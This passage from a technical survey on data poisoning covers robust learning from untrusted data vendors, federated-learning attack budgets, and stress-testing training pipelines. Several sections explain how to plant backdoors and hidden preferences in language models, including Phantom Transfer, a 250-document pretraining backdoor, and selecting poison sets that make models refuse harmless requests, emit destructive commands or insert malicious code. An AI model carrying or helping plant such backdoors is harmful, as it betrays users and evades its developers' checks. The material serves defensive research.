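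Their main contribution is a way to use prior knowledge about the shape of a distribution. For instance, a demand curve may follow a few smooth pieces even if it covers thousands of prices. With that knowledge, the number of batches needed grows very slowly with the number of prices. For the general problem, *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) aims for the same error as Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm, up to a constant.

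*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extends the approach from estimating quantities, such as how much mail is spam, to training classifiers, such as a spam filter. Each candidate filter disagrees with the label on some set of labelled emails, and the probability of that set is the filter's error rate. If the batches that remain after cleaning give nearly the right probability for all these sets, they also give nearly the right error rate for every filter, so ERM can pick a good one. Its error rate then exceeds that of the best filter by order ε/√k, up to a logarithmic factor.

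This result applies to any class with a finite VC dimension, but the general algorithm is not efficient. Jain and Orlitsky give a fast version for rules that divide a single number into intervals, such as "flag messages with between 5 and 20 links". The general theorem also requires many sources. For a linear filter with 1,000 features and a tenth of the batches hostile, it requires on the order of 900,000 batches of 1,000 emails each. Nobody has that many data vendors, though a keyboard maker might have that many users.

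### A few vendors with large deliveries

The method of Konstantinov and colleagues suits a small number of vendors, as long as fewer than half are hostile. It compares every pair of deliveries by their discrepancy, the largest difference between any single rule's error rates on the two deliveries. If a filter misclassifies 2 per cent of one vendor's emails and 30 per cent of another's, the discrepancy between the two deliveries is at least 28 percentage points.

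The learner keeps a delivery if it is close to at least half of the others, then merges the deliveries it kept and trains on them as usual. Honest deliveries pass because they are close to each other. A hostile delivery can pass only if it is close to at least one honest delivery, and then any rule's error rate on it must be close to the rule's true error rate.

With one hostile vendor out of five and 10,000 rows from each, the excess error is of order

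1/√40,000 + 0.2/√10,000 = 0.7 percentage points,

leaving aside constants, logarithms and the complexity of the class. The first term comes from the 40,000 honest rows and the second from the attacker. Training on one honest vendor alone would give 1 point on the same scale, so buying from all five is worthwhile even though one is hostile. The learner doesn't need to know how many vendors are hostile.

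The attacker's part of the error shrinks only if each vendor delivers more rows. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that adding vendors is not enough if the share of hostile vendors stays the same. Their results also do not account for computing time, and calculating a discrepancy exactly can be as hard as empirical risk minimization (ERM).

### Checking vendors against trusted data

A buyer with a small set of trustworthy examples can compare each vendor with that set instead of relying on an honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, calculate the discrepancy dᵢ between each source i and the trusted set. They then choose weights wᵢ, which add up to 1, to minimise

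sum of wᵢdᵢ + λ × √(sum of wᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of rows from source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted set. The second favours spreading the weight over many rows, and λ sets the balance between them. At one extreme the learner merges everything, and at the other it uses only the closest source.

For a classifier, the buyer can estimate the discrepancy with ordinary training software. The buyer flips all the labels in one of the two datasets and trains a classifier on both together. If the classifier fits this combined data well, it is accurate on one dataset and inaccurate on the other under the original labels.

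In one experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert divided animal photographs into a trusted set of 500 images and 59 other sources of 500 each. They corrupted some of the sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling labels or blurring pictures. The classifiers had to recognise 85 attributes, such as whether an animal is black, which gave 510 combinations of attribute and corruption. Their method was never significantly worse than any of the three alternatives, and the table gives the number of combinations in which it was significantly better than each.

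| Corrupted sources, out of 59 | Better than trusted data alone | Better than merging everything | Better than the median of separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 115 | 47 |
| 30 | 487 | 370 | 336 |
| 50 | 442 | 468 | 504 |
| 59 | 0 | 484 | 499 |

Taking the median of separate models works well only while most sources are clean. When 50 of the 59 sources are corrupted, the weighted method still gains from the nine clean ones. When all 59 are corrupted, it matches training on the trusted set alone, which is the best possible result in that case.

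These corruptions affected every image in a bad source, and nobody designed them to evade the comparison. As with gold questions, a vendor that corrupted only one bank's mail would pass unless the trusted set included enough of that mail.

### When most vendors are hostile

If at least half of the sources are hostile, no algorithm can reliably learn the true distribution from the batches alone. For example, three hostile vendors out of five can agree on an invented distribution, and the buyer cannot tell which group is honest.

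In list-decodable learning, the goal is instead to produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is approximately right. If the honest and hostile vendors each support a consistent answer, the learner returns both. Qiao and Valiant suggest that a list of about 1/(1 − ε) answers might be enough when a fraction ε of the vendors is hostile, which is two or three answers if three vendors in five are hostile. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) studies regression in this setting, partly to see whether larger batches can avoid running times that grow exponentially as honest sources become rarer.

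The learner can then use a little trusted data to pick the right answer from the list. If one candidate filter misclassifies 5 per cent of emails and another 30 per cent, testing both on a hundred trusted emails will almost always show which is better, whereas training a filter from scratch would take far more.

Trusted data can also be used earlier, during the estimation itself. Zhang, Ke and colleagues, in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, look for the directions in which the sources disagree most, then estimate the average from trusted data in those directions and from untrusted data in the rest. The trusted set can be small because it is used only where the sources disagree most.

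### Where real vendors break the assumptions

Most of these theorems assume many sources. With five vendors, one hostile vendor makes ε 20 per cent, far above Qiao and Valiant's limit of one in 900. Jain and Orlitsky's first algorithm tolerates 20 per cent, but it needs on the order of 15,000 batches for a distribution over 1,000 outcomes. The buyer could split five deliveries of 10,000 rows each into 15,000 batches, but each batch would have only about three rows, and the error would again be of order 0.1.

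A buyer may also have fewer independent sources than vendors. The attack on LiteLLM affected thousands of firms, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). If three of the buyer's five vendors use the same compromised software or hire the same labelling firm, one attacker may control a majority.

Honest vendors also differ by design, since a buyer may go to one for medical questions and another for legal ones. The distance η between such vendors and any common target can be close to 1, which makes the guarantee useless. The filter of Konstantinov and colleagues also fails here, because it might reject the only honest medical vendor for being unlike the rest.

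In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) let the correct answer differ between honest sources. They found that a common defence, which scores each source by its distance from the others, can miss a coordinated attack. Suppose the learner estimates d averages from n rows per source. Sampling error moves each honest source about √(d/n) from its true position in a random direction. Hostile sources can all move that same distance in one direction, which shifts the overall average by about ε√(d/n) while each source looks normal.

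The best possible error from contamination is of order ε/√n. With 1,000 averages, n = 10,000 rows per source and ε = 0.1, that is 0.001, compared with about 0.03 for the scoring method. Tian and colleagues get close to the lower figure with a filter based on how all the sources vary together. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, 2026) also combines wholly hostile users with honest users who deviate somewhat from the target.

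A buyer can make vendors easier to compare by sending them all some of the same items to label, mixed in with their ordinary work. Differences in speciality then matter less, because honest vendors should mostly agree on the shared items. The buyer still learns little from this comparison about items that only one vendor receives.

The model has a more serious gap when a backdoor is small. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant one during pretraining. If a vendor hides 250 poisoned rows in a delivery of 10,000, the share of rows with any given property, such as being marked as spam or containing the trigger, changes by at most 2.5 percentage points. When a fifth of the batches are hostile, Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm gives a score of zero to any batch of this size whose share is within 6.3 points of the median, so it would not penalise the vendor.

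A tighter threshold would not solve the problem if honest vendors differ by more than 2.5 percentage points. One vendor's staff may begin 3 per cent of their answers with a phrase that no other vendor uses, and an algorithm that compares frequencies can hardly distinguish this from a trigger phrase in 2.5 per cent of rows. If the poisoned rows are a random 2.5 per cent of what the vendor supplies, the vendor's distribution is within 0.025 of an honest one. The vendor therefore counts as honest under a model with η set to 0.025 or more, and the model's guarantee still holds with the backdoor in place.

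Splitting and voting can protect against this if the buyer trains one model per vendor. A trigger planted by one vendor affects only one of the five votes. If the vote on a message is at least four to one, no single vendor could have changed the result, whatever data it delivered. However, a model trained only on legal questions is not much use for voting on medical questions.

### Poison that survives inspection

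*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack whose bad rows a buyer would mostly miss, even after reading the data or having another AI model screen it.

Draganov and colleagues had a "teacher" model answer the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset. They told it to give short answers and to feel positively about a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which a judge model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as one that converted 15 degrees Celsius to "59°".

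"Student" models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the target, even when the teacher came from a different company. The table gives the percentage of 50 questions, such as "Name your favourite president", that GPT-4.1 answered with the target after training on answers from Google's Gemma 3. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target.

| Defence applied to the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
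|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of rows removed | 64 | 80 | 33 | 50 |
| Unusual words filtered, using a clean copy for comparison | 80 | 88 | 20 | 52 |
| Judge model that knew the attack and target | 66 | 64 | 22 | 56 |
| Every answer paraphrased | 44 | 60 | 8 | 44 |

None of the 11 defences consistently stopped the poison, though some helped. One, the random removal in the first row, was a control. Paraphrasing cut the Reagan result from 78 to 24 per cent on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, and a classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped the Stalin attack on that model completely. But the word filters and judge models flagged no more than 6 per cent of the poisoned rows, about as many as in clean data. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

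Judging a whole delivery may work better than judging its rows. The trained classifier sorted answers into five types, clean and the four poisons, with about 30 per cent accuracy, when guessing would give 20 per cent. Draganov and colleagues used it to delete individual rows, but it is too inaccurate for that. Over 1,000 rows, however, chance moves the result by only about 1.3 points, so a ten-point difference would stand out. Large batches give the same advantage in Qiao and Valiant's model. A real buyer would not have samples of the poison to train on, though, and honest differences between vendors could also affect the classifier's results.

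Buying data from several vendors offers some protection against Phantom Transfer, because the attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data, unlike the backdoor that needed 250 documents. A set with 2,000 poisoned rows and 3,000 clean ones worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The main experiments used entirely poisoned data, so the greatest danger is to a company that buys a whole fine-tuning set from one vendor. Vendors that resell machine-made answers as human work add to the danger, because whoever controls the teacher model's instructions can poison the data without the vendor knowing.

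Any poison is most concentrated before deliveries are merged, which is also a reason to test each vendor's delivery separately. A buyer can fine-tune a small model on one delivery and question it. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models trained on the ordinary version of the poison, a judge detected something wrong every time, but it also raised a false alarm in 30 per cent of tests on a clean model. The method did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger, such as a mention of Reagan that made the model favour Catholicism. They therefore recommend combining such tests with records of where the data came from and checks on the whole dataset.

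## Setting the attacker's strength: between pessimism and practicality

After choosing a type of corruption model, a defender still has to assume a budget and a level of knowledge for the attacker. If the assumed budget is too small, the guarantee doesn't cover the real attack, but if it is too large, the defender gives up accuracy, computing time and good data to guard against an attacker stronger than any who may exist.

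### Why assume a strong attacker

Attackers can read about a published defence and change their methods, while a model may stay in use for years. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, therefore bound the damage from an attacker who watches a model learn from a stream of data and chooses each poisoned example in response. They assume no limit on the attacker's knowledge, because attackers can sometimes work out a hidden model's parameters from its predictions. But they can compute their bounds only for simple tasks, namely estimating averages and training linear classifiers.

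Underestimating the attacker can also lead to expensive retraining. A developer who discovers a backdoor could return to a version of the model saved before the first poisoned document, but this may mean repeating almost all of the training. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) calculate in *TARE* that if 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through training, the first will appear after about 0.4 per cent of it.

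Budgets that once looked small have also turned out to be larger than an attacker needs. Zhang and colleagues' main budget was 0.1 per cent of pretraining data, far more than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. In the latter study 100 documents were too few, but it may not be safe to assume that an attacker always needs more than that. In a different set-up, on a model with 410 million parameters, Xu, Xu and Zhu had success rates of 60 to 79 per cent with just 50.

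### The federated-learning debate

The argument for realism is most developed in federated learning, where phones or other devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Each device, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a server, which averages the updates. An attacker who controls a client can poison its data, or can take over its software and send any update, which is called model poisoning. In both cases the budget is the share of clients the attacker controls.

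Earlier research on attacks that lower overall accuracy commonly assumed that 20 to 50 per cent of clients were hostile. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that a realistic limit is 0.1 per cent for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. At the paper's estimate of $25 per device, those phones would cost over $6 billion, compared with $25 million for 0.1 per cent of installations.

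At these lower budgets, the attacks did limited damage in most tests, even when the server simply averaged the updates. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent, and model poisoning reduced it to 82.9. But on a dataset of shopping records, model poisoning by one client in 10,000 reduced accuracy by nine points. A simple defence called norm-bounding, which shrinks any unusually large update to a fixed size, kept the drop in accuracy to one point or less on all three datasets tested.

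Plain averaging did well partly because the server used only 25 to 50 clients in each round of training. If one client in 10,000 is hostile and each round uses 50 clients, about one round in 200 includes a hostile client. Real systems can use up to 5,000 clients per round, and at that size about two rounds in five would include one. The norm-bounding result is therefore a better basis for a real system than the one for plain averaging.

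Critics of these limits argue that hostile clients can be much cheaper. *MPAF* (2022) points out that an attacker can run many imitation phones on one computer with free software. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) also describes a hybrid attack, in which a few hijacked clients help launch many more fake ones. If an imitation phone costs 10 cents, a million cost $100,000 instead of $25 million. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service already blocks fake clients, but the 26 million bot accounts found on Hotmail suggest that large services can't count on this.

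Researchers who aim for realism also disagree about what share of clients to assume is hostile. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) re-tested published attacks with 1 to 10 per cent of clients hostile. Several attacks that had looked strong in idealised tests became unreliable or noticeably damaged the model's normal accuracy. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) also allows up to 10 per cent, and its attack reduced accuracy by 8.98 per cent under a leading defence. Its hostile clients use only correctly labelled data but train mostly on the examples that are hardest for the model. *XFED* (2026) says attacks typically require about 20 per cent of clients and argues that malware could supply them.

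These "practical" budgets range from 0.01 to 20 per cent, so a defender should check how hard it would be for an attacker to gain control of a client in their own system before adopting one. The lowest limits are reasonable if the service can verify that each client is a real phone, but too low if anyone can register a fake one. They also come from tests of attacks on overall accuracy, so they don't show how many clients a backdoor needs.

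### Attacks under fair comparison

Published success rates can exaggerate what attackers can do outside the laboratory. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) re-tested attacks that slightly alter training images to make a network misclassify a chosen photograph or any photograph with a trigger. The feature collision attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time in roughly its original set-up. Its success rate fell to 51 per cent when the network was trained with a more common method and with randomly flipped and cropped images, as is standard practice. The convex polytope attack's rate fell from 88 to 19 per cent. Feature collision succeeded only 7 per cent of the time when the target photograph was mirrored.

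Newer attacks did better on the standard benchmark. With 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images poisoned, five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, but the sixth, gradient matching, succeeded 26 per cent of the time. On a harder dataset with 250 poisoned images, two attacks succeeded 32 and 44 per cent of the time. A defender who had based the budget on the older attacks would have underestimated the newer ones within a year or two.

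An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to make a network misclassify each of 100 photographs of planes as each of the nine other classes. With 1 per cent of the training data poisoned and an attacker who knew the network, the average success rate was 79 per cent. But 59 per cent of the attacks worked in every trial, while 17 per cent worked in fewer than 40 per cent of trials.

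Photographs that clean networks classify correctly throughout training are harder to attack. For some wrong classes, attacks on these photographs succeeded as little as 47 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for photographs that clean networks often got wrong. A defender can measure how consistently clean networks classify a photograph, without running an attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also use the weights of a clean model to calculate the minimum share of training data that must be poisoned for each target. This minimum applies to one set of poisoned weights, and others might need less poison, so it is better for ranking targets than for setting a safe limit.

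These differences help the defender only when the attacker can't switch to an easier target. A spammer who wants one particular message delivered may need a large budget if that message is a hard target. An attacker satisfied with any misclassified photograph will choose an easy one, so the average success rate understates the danger.

### Estimating the budget

A defender can estimate the budget from what bad examples cost and what the attacker can afford. Suppose an email provider trains its filter on ten million "not spam" votes a month and worries about a spammer with fake accounts. The prices and rates here are invented for illustration.

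1. **Find the cost per accepted example.** An account costs 10 cents and can cast five votes, so a vote costs 2 cents. If the provider detects and removes 90 per cent of fake accounts, each vote that reaches the training set costs 20 cents.
2. **Estimate the attacker's money.** If the spammer expects to earn $1,000 from the campaign, spending more than that on votes makes no sense. That pays for 5,000 accepted votes.
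3. **Check the attacker's access.** If sign-up limits allow the spammer at most 50,000 accounts, up to 25,000 votes could get through. The money runs out first, so the estimate stays at 5,000.
4. **Add a margin.** Accounts might cost 5 cents, and the provider might miss 20 per cent of fake ones. Each mistake would double the number of accepted votes, so the provider should plan for 20,000, or 0.2 per cent of the data.

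The margin in the last step comes from specific doubts about the estimates, so the provider can reduce it by checking account prices or testing its detector. If the provider instead multiplied by an arbitrary safety factor, it could not tell from that factor which estimate to improve.

Some attackers don't expect to make money. If they are protesters, the defender can estimate how many will take part and how much data each can contribute. Money may hardly matter to a government, in which case the amount of data it can poison depends on its access to the training data and on how much the defender filters out.

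An attacker's choice of targets can greatly change the cost. Graf and colleagues estimated that 3.4 per cent of web pages accept comments, that a crawler's software keeps 71.9 per cent of comments on those pages, and that 5.5 per cent of the resulting pages pass the filters. If each attempt costs 1 cent, an attacker who tries random pages pays more than $7 per accepted document, while one who first looks for pages with comment sections pays about 25 cents per document, or $63 for 250.

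### Filters as exchange rates

An attacker can offset a filter that removes 90 per cent of poisoned documents by submitting ten times as many. In general, if a filter removes a share s of the poison, the attacker has to submit 1/(1 − s) times as much. Xu, Xu and Zhu apply this to an attacker who needs 250 documents. Removing 90 per cent raises the number to 2,500, and removing 99 per cent raises it to 25,000, which is still feasible on the web. They recommend reporting a filter's strength as this factor, here 10 or 100, and found no defence paper that did so.

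The exchange rate is useful only when combined with a price. At 25 cents per document, a filter with a rate of 100 raises the cost of 250 accepted documents from $63 to $6,300. That might deter a hobbyist but not a government. If each hostile source is a $25 phone, even a rate of 10 makes a large attack much more expensive.

The calculation assumes that the filter catches each document independently, but real filters may catch every copy of one attack and miss every copy of another. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a filter for image-and-text data against several attacks, and *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested one for recordings of spoken commands. The table converts some of their results into exchange rates.

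| Filter and attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech filter, most attacks | Over 98% | At most 8% | Over 50 |
| TraceGuard against TokenSwap, 25% of data poisoned | 100% | One third | No number of copies is enough |
| TraceGuard against Concept-Guided Backdoor, 20% poisoned | 3.4% | Not given | 1.03 |
| TraceGuard against BadCLIP++, under 5% poisoned | 0% | About 10% | 1 |

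An attacker with a choice of attacks will pick the one that requires the lowest poisoning rate, so the defender should use that rate to estimate the attacker's budget. Even a high required rate may not stop the attacker. The attack on the speech system needed only a few dozen poisoned recordings, so an attacker with a few thousand could still succeed.

When an attack depends on the poisoned share of the data, the defender also has to count the clean data that the filter removes. If the filter removes a share s of the poisoned data and a share c of the clean data, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples falls by a factor of (1 − c)/(1 − s). For the speech filter this is about 0.92/0.02, or 46. The web filters that Graf and colleagues studied are much weaker by this measure. They let through 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments and 7.2 per cent of pages with natural ones. The attacker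 needs 18 times as many documents to get the same number through, but the poisoned share falls by a factor of at most 1.3.

The exchange rate also depends on the attacker's goal. Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite the training text removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of false claims, so an attacker would need to plant only about 1.5 false claims for each one that survives. Advertisements failed completely as a way to plant text because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

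### How much the attacker knows

The safest assumption is that the attacker knows the defence. A defence can become public through a paper, a leak or a former employee, and replacing it may mean retraining the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume this even though they strictly limit the attacker's budget. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) assumes that the attacker knows less. Its attacker runs fake clients and sees the shared model, because the server sends it to every client, but doesn't know the defence or see honest clients' data.

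Attacks on particular images can work much better when the attacker knows the victim's model. In one test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the bullseye polytope attack always succeeded when the attacker had the victim's network, but succeeded only 10.5 per cent of the time on other networks. A company that fine-tunes a publicly available model should plan for an attacker who has that model, since anyone can download it. A company that trains its own model and keeps it private has some reason to expect a success rate closer to the lower figure.

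### What excess caution costs

A defence can reduce accuracy even when K, the number of corrupted examples, is zero. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared ways of combining updates from 1,000 honest clients on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging, norm-bounding and a trimmed mean all reached 86.6 per cent accuracy. The median reached 84.2 per cent, a method with certified guarantees 74.2 per cent, and Krum, which is designed for a large share of hostile clients, 46.9 per cent.

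Some of this loss comes from discarding unusual honest data. Suppose 8 of 100 clients write in a minority language and all send a value of 1 for some weight in the model, while the other 92 send 0. The average is 0.08, so the model learns a little from the eight. A trimmed mean designed to tolerate up to ten hostile clients discards the ten highest and ten lowest values. The remaining values average 0, so the model learns nothing from the eight, even though no client was hostile.

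This problem is worse when data differs a lot between clients. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that if clients' data is varied enough and attackers can change only labels, plain averaging has the lowest possible error up to a constant factor. Methods designed to withstand arbitrary updates can do worse, so a defender who assumes model poisoning when the attacker can only flip labels may get less protection as well as lower accuracy.

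Defending against a stronger assumed attacker also takes more computing. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that discards fewer updates, compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 clients. Norm-bounding processes each update only once. Some problems, such as training a linear filter under agnostic noise, probably have no efficient method.

To decide whether a defence is worth its cost, the defender needs to know how likely an attack is. For defences that repair a trained model, Xu, Xu and Zhu give the expected loss of accuracy as

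(1 − p) × loss on a clean model + p × loss on a poisoned model,

where p is the probability that the model is poisoned. In one of their tests, further training on clean data cost 0.13 points on a clean model and 1.01 on a poisoned one. Fine-pruning, which also removes little-used parts of the network, cost 1.05 points on a clean model but raised a poisoned model's accuracy by 0.22. Further training is therefore the cheaper choice unless p is above about 43 per cent. Most papers report only the loss on poisoned models, which would make fine-pruning look better at every p. The ranking may differ for other attacks, since such reversals did not hold up statistically in tests on two of them.

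A defender can use the same reasoning when designing a learner. Bose and colleagues choose the settings that minimise the loss on clean data plus κ times the largest loss an attacker could cause. If the attacker always does as much damage as the bound allows, this is the same as minimising expected loss with κ = p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of an attack. A κ of 1/9 corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of attack, and a κ of 1 to a 50 per cent chance.

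### When most bad data is random

In many datasets, most wrong labels are careless mistakes and only a few are deliberate. Suppose 4 per cent of labels are random errors and an attacker can change another 1 per cent. Agnostic noise with η = 5 per cent covers both, but it only guarantees that ERM's true error is at most 10 per cent. Treating the random and deliberate errors separately gives a much better guarantee.

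Let ρ be the rate of random flips and η the share of labels that the attacker changes. Before the attack, a filter that is wrong on a share g of mail disagrees with more labels than the correct filter does, by (1 − 2ρ)g. Each label the attacker changes can reduce this difference by at most two labels, because it can add one disagreement for the correct filter and remove one for the wrong filter. The wrong filter can therefore win only if (1 − 2ρ)g is at most 2η, so with enough data

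true error ≤ 2η / (1 − 2ρ).

With ρ = 4 per cent and η = 1 per cent, the limit is about 2.2 per cent instead of 10. The same formula holds if the careless errors are Massart noise with a bound of ρ, because the correct filter's lead is then at least as large. If honest annotators mislabel the hardest emails 30 per cent of the time, ρ becomes 30 per cent and the limit rises to 5 per cent.

The formula also shows that a safety margin is most useful on the hostile share. Doubling that share from 1 to 2 per cent raises the limit from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent, while doubling the random error rate from 4 to 8 per cent raises it only from 2.2 to 2.4 per cent. An audit can measure the total error rate but usually can't tell which errors were deliberate, so the defender has to estimate the hostile share from the attacker's money and access. Errors that many annotators share, such as those from one chatbot,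 belong in the hostile share unless they fit the Massart model.

Separating the two kinds of error improves the guarantee but doesn't make ERM easier to compute, so a defender with many features may have to use a method without this guarantee.

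## Checking the choice by attacking the pipeline

A defender can test whether a corruption model is too mild by poisoning a copy of the pipeline. The defender learns little from a weak attack, because almost any pipeline can withstand one.

### Running the test

1. **Measure the access that each channel really gives.** The testers open accounts, submit data and count what reaches the training set, instead of trusting the documented limits.
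2. **Build the strongest attack that this access allows.** The testers may do anything the channel permits, even if the chosen corruption model forbids it. An attack designed to fit the model can't reveal that the model is too mild.
3. **Tell the testers how the defence works.** They get its code and thresholds, and can change the attack after each failure.
4. **Compare the damage with what the guarantee allows.** The defender retrains several times, because an attack can fail in one training run and succeed in the next.

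Suppose a company has 10,000 emails to label, 500 of them from one bank. It assigns emails to workers at random and trusts its honest workers, so it assumes Massart noise with a bound of 5 per cent, the share of labels it expects from hostile workers. The testers discover that a worker can decline an email and get another. They keep declining until they have mislabelled 400 of the bank's emails, which is 4 per cent of the data. The retrained filter gets all the bank's mail wrong, so its error is 5 per cent, although under the Massart guarantee it should approach zero. Agnostic noise with η = 5 per cent allows an error of up to 10 per cent, so it covers this attack.

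The company could have rejected the Massart model before retraining, because the flip rate on the bank's mail was 80 per cent. An attack that breaks a model's rules shows that the model is too mild, even if the attack does little damage.

### Attackers who know the filter

Many pipelines discard unusual examples before training. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters with support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier. The filters defeated every existing attack tested, but Koh and colleagues then designed three new attacks to evade them. Adding poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean data raised a spam classifier's error from 3 to 24 per cent and a film-review classifier's error from 12 to 29 per cent.

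Anomaly filters suit independent errors, such as sensor faults, which tend to be isolated. An attacker who knows the filter can coordinate the poison so that no single example looks unusual. One filter removes emails that are far from their nearest neighbours, so the attacker plants a cluster of near-identical emails. Another removes emails that a first version of the classifier fits badly, but training on a cluster of poison makes the classifier more likely to fit it. A third removes emails too far from the average of their class, and the attacker can calculate the limit and stay within it. When Koh and colleagues left the clustering out of one attack, the classifier's error rose no higher than 11 per cent under two of the filters.

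These attacks only add examples, so they fit adaptive additive contamination. Under that model, and with enough data, ERM would have an error of at most about 6 per cent on the spam task, which is 3 per cent without poison plus at most 3 points from the poison. The measured error was 24 per cent, but this doesn't show that the corruption model is too mild, because the guarantee is for a learner that minimises the number of errors, while a support vector machine minimises a penalty that grows with the size of each error. The training set was also small, with 4,137 emails for over 5,000 word counts. A harsher corruption model would fix neither problem, so a defender who sees excessive damage should check whether the attack broke the corruption model's rules before choosing a harsher one.

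The advice to reveal the defence to testers comes from a long series of failed defences. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and that later researchers broke seven of nine defences from a single conference and then thirteen more. In each case, the attackers adapted their method to the defence.

Adapting the attack can also show which part of a defence is weak. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests a filter for text-summarisation data that flags examples with unusual influence on training. The filter found 90.4 per cent of the poison at first, but 73.8 per cent when the attacker spread the poison evenly across levels of influence. A second check, on the finished models, still detected every poisoned model, though their average score was only 8.1, against a detection threshold of 7.5.

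An attacker may not need to know which defence is in use. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), a single attack designed to avoid detection got past existing defences, and some defended models did worse than an unprotected one. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors that uses valid program files with features close to those of normal files. In most combinations of detector and defence, the defence did little to reduce the attack's success. One defence was splitting and voting with five parts, which can certify even a unanimous answer against at most two added files.

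### Searching for the strongest poison

Testers who poison randomly chosen examples can greatly underestimate an attacker with the same budget. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors during fine-tuning and varied only which examples they poisoned, keeping the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples fixed. The attacks' success rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent across three backdoors in the language model Llama 3 8B.

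Their method trains a small model to predict, from the text of a set of poisoned examples, how well the set will work. It uses this model to score hundreds of thousands of candidate sets, fine-tunes the victim on only the most promising, and uses the results to improve the small model's predictions. The table gives success rates in per cent on new inputs that contain the trigger.

| Backdoor | Model | Training runs | Average random set | Best random set | Selected set |
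|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | Llama 3 8B | 1,500 | 4 | 39 | 72 |
| Outputs a destructive command | Llama 3 8B | 1,500 | 39 | 76 | 92 |
| Agrees to harmful requests | Llama 3 8B | 1,500 | 28 | 52 | 67 |
| Inserts malicious code | Qwen3-4B | 1,200 | Not given | 47 | 67 |
| Buys a chosen product | Qwen3-4B | 750 | Not given | 84 | 91 |
| Refuses harmless requests | SmolLM-360M | About 370 | Not given | About 44 | 68 |
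| Refuses harmless requests | Kimi-K2.5 | 200 | 16 | 46 | 72 |

The search for one small Llama benchmark took about 76 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly $75 to $150 of rented computing. Fine-tuning took nearly all of that time, with 1,500 runs of about three minutes each. For larger runs, Muhamed and colleagues trained the predictor on small ones and then tested about ten sets at full scale. This raised average success on the three Llama backdoors from 28 per cent for random sets to 69 per cent. They also attacked Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a commercial fine-tuning service without seeing its weights.

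Testers can't find the best set by ranking examples one at a time, because each example's effect depends on the others in the set. For the first backdoor in the table, Muhamed and colleagues built a set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most. The set succeeded 0 per cent of the time with two examples, 33 per cent with three and 76 per cent with four. Four copies of the best single example never succeeded.

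The type of prompt also matters. The strongest sets for the refusal backdoor favoured open-ended requests, such as descriptions and summaries. Draganov and colleagues found the same for their hidden preferences. In their tests, 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts made a model name the target more than half the time, compared with under 20 per cent for moderately open-ended prompts. But short factual prompts worked best for the destructive command, so testers should try several types.

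A defender who can't run the full search should at least report the result for the best random set instead of the average, which would have raised the reported figure for the Llama backdoors from 24 to 56 per cent. The defender should also repeat training with different random seeds. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data, the selected sets failed completely under one training method, but under the more common one they still succeeded up to 71 per cent of the time on some seeds. The study did not test the selected sets against active defences or in pretraining.

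### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack that does 4 points of damage proves that the worst case is at least 4 points, but a better attack may do more. Certificates give an upper bound on the damage from any attack that the corruption model permits.

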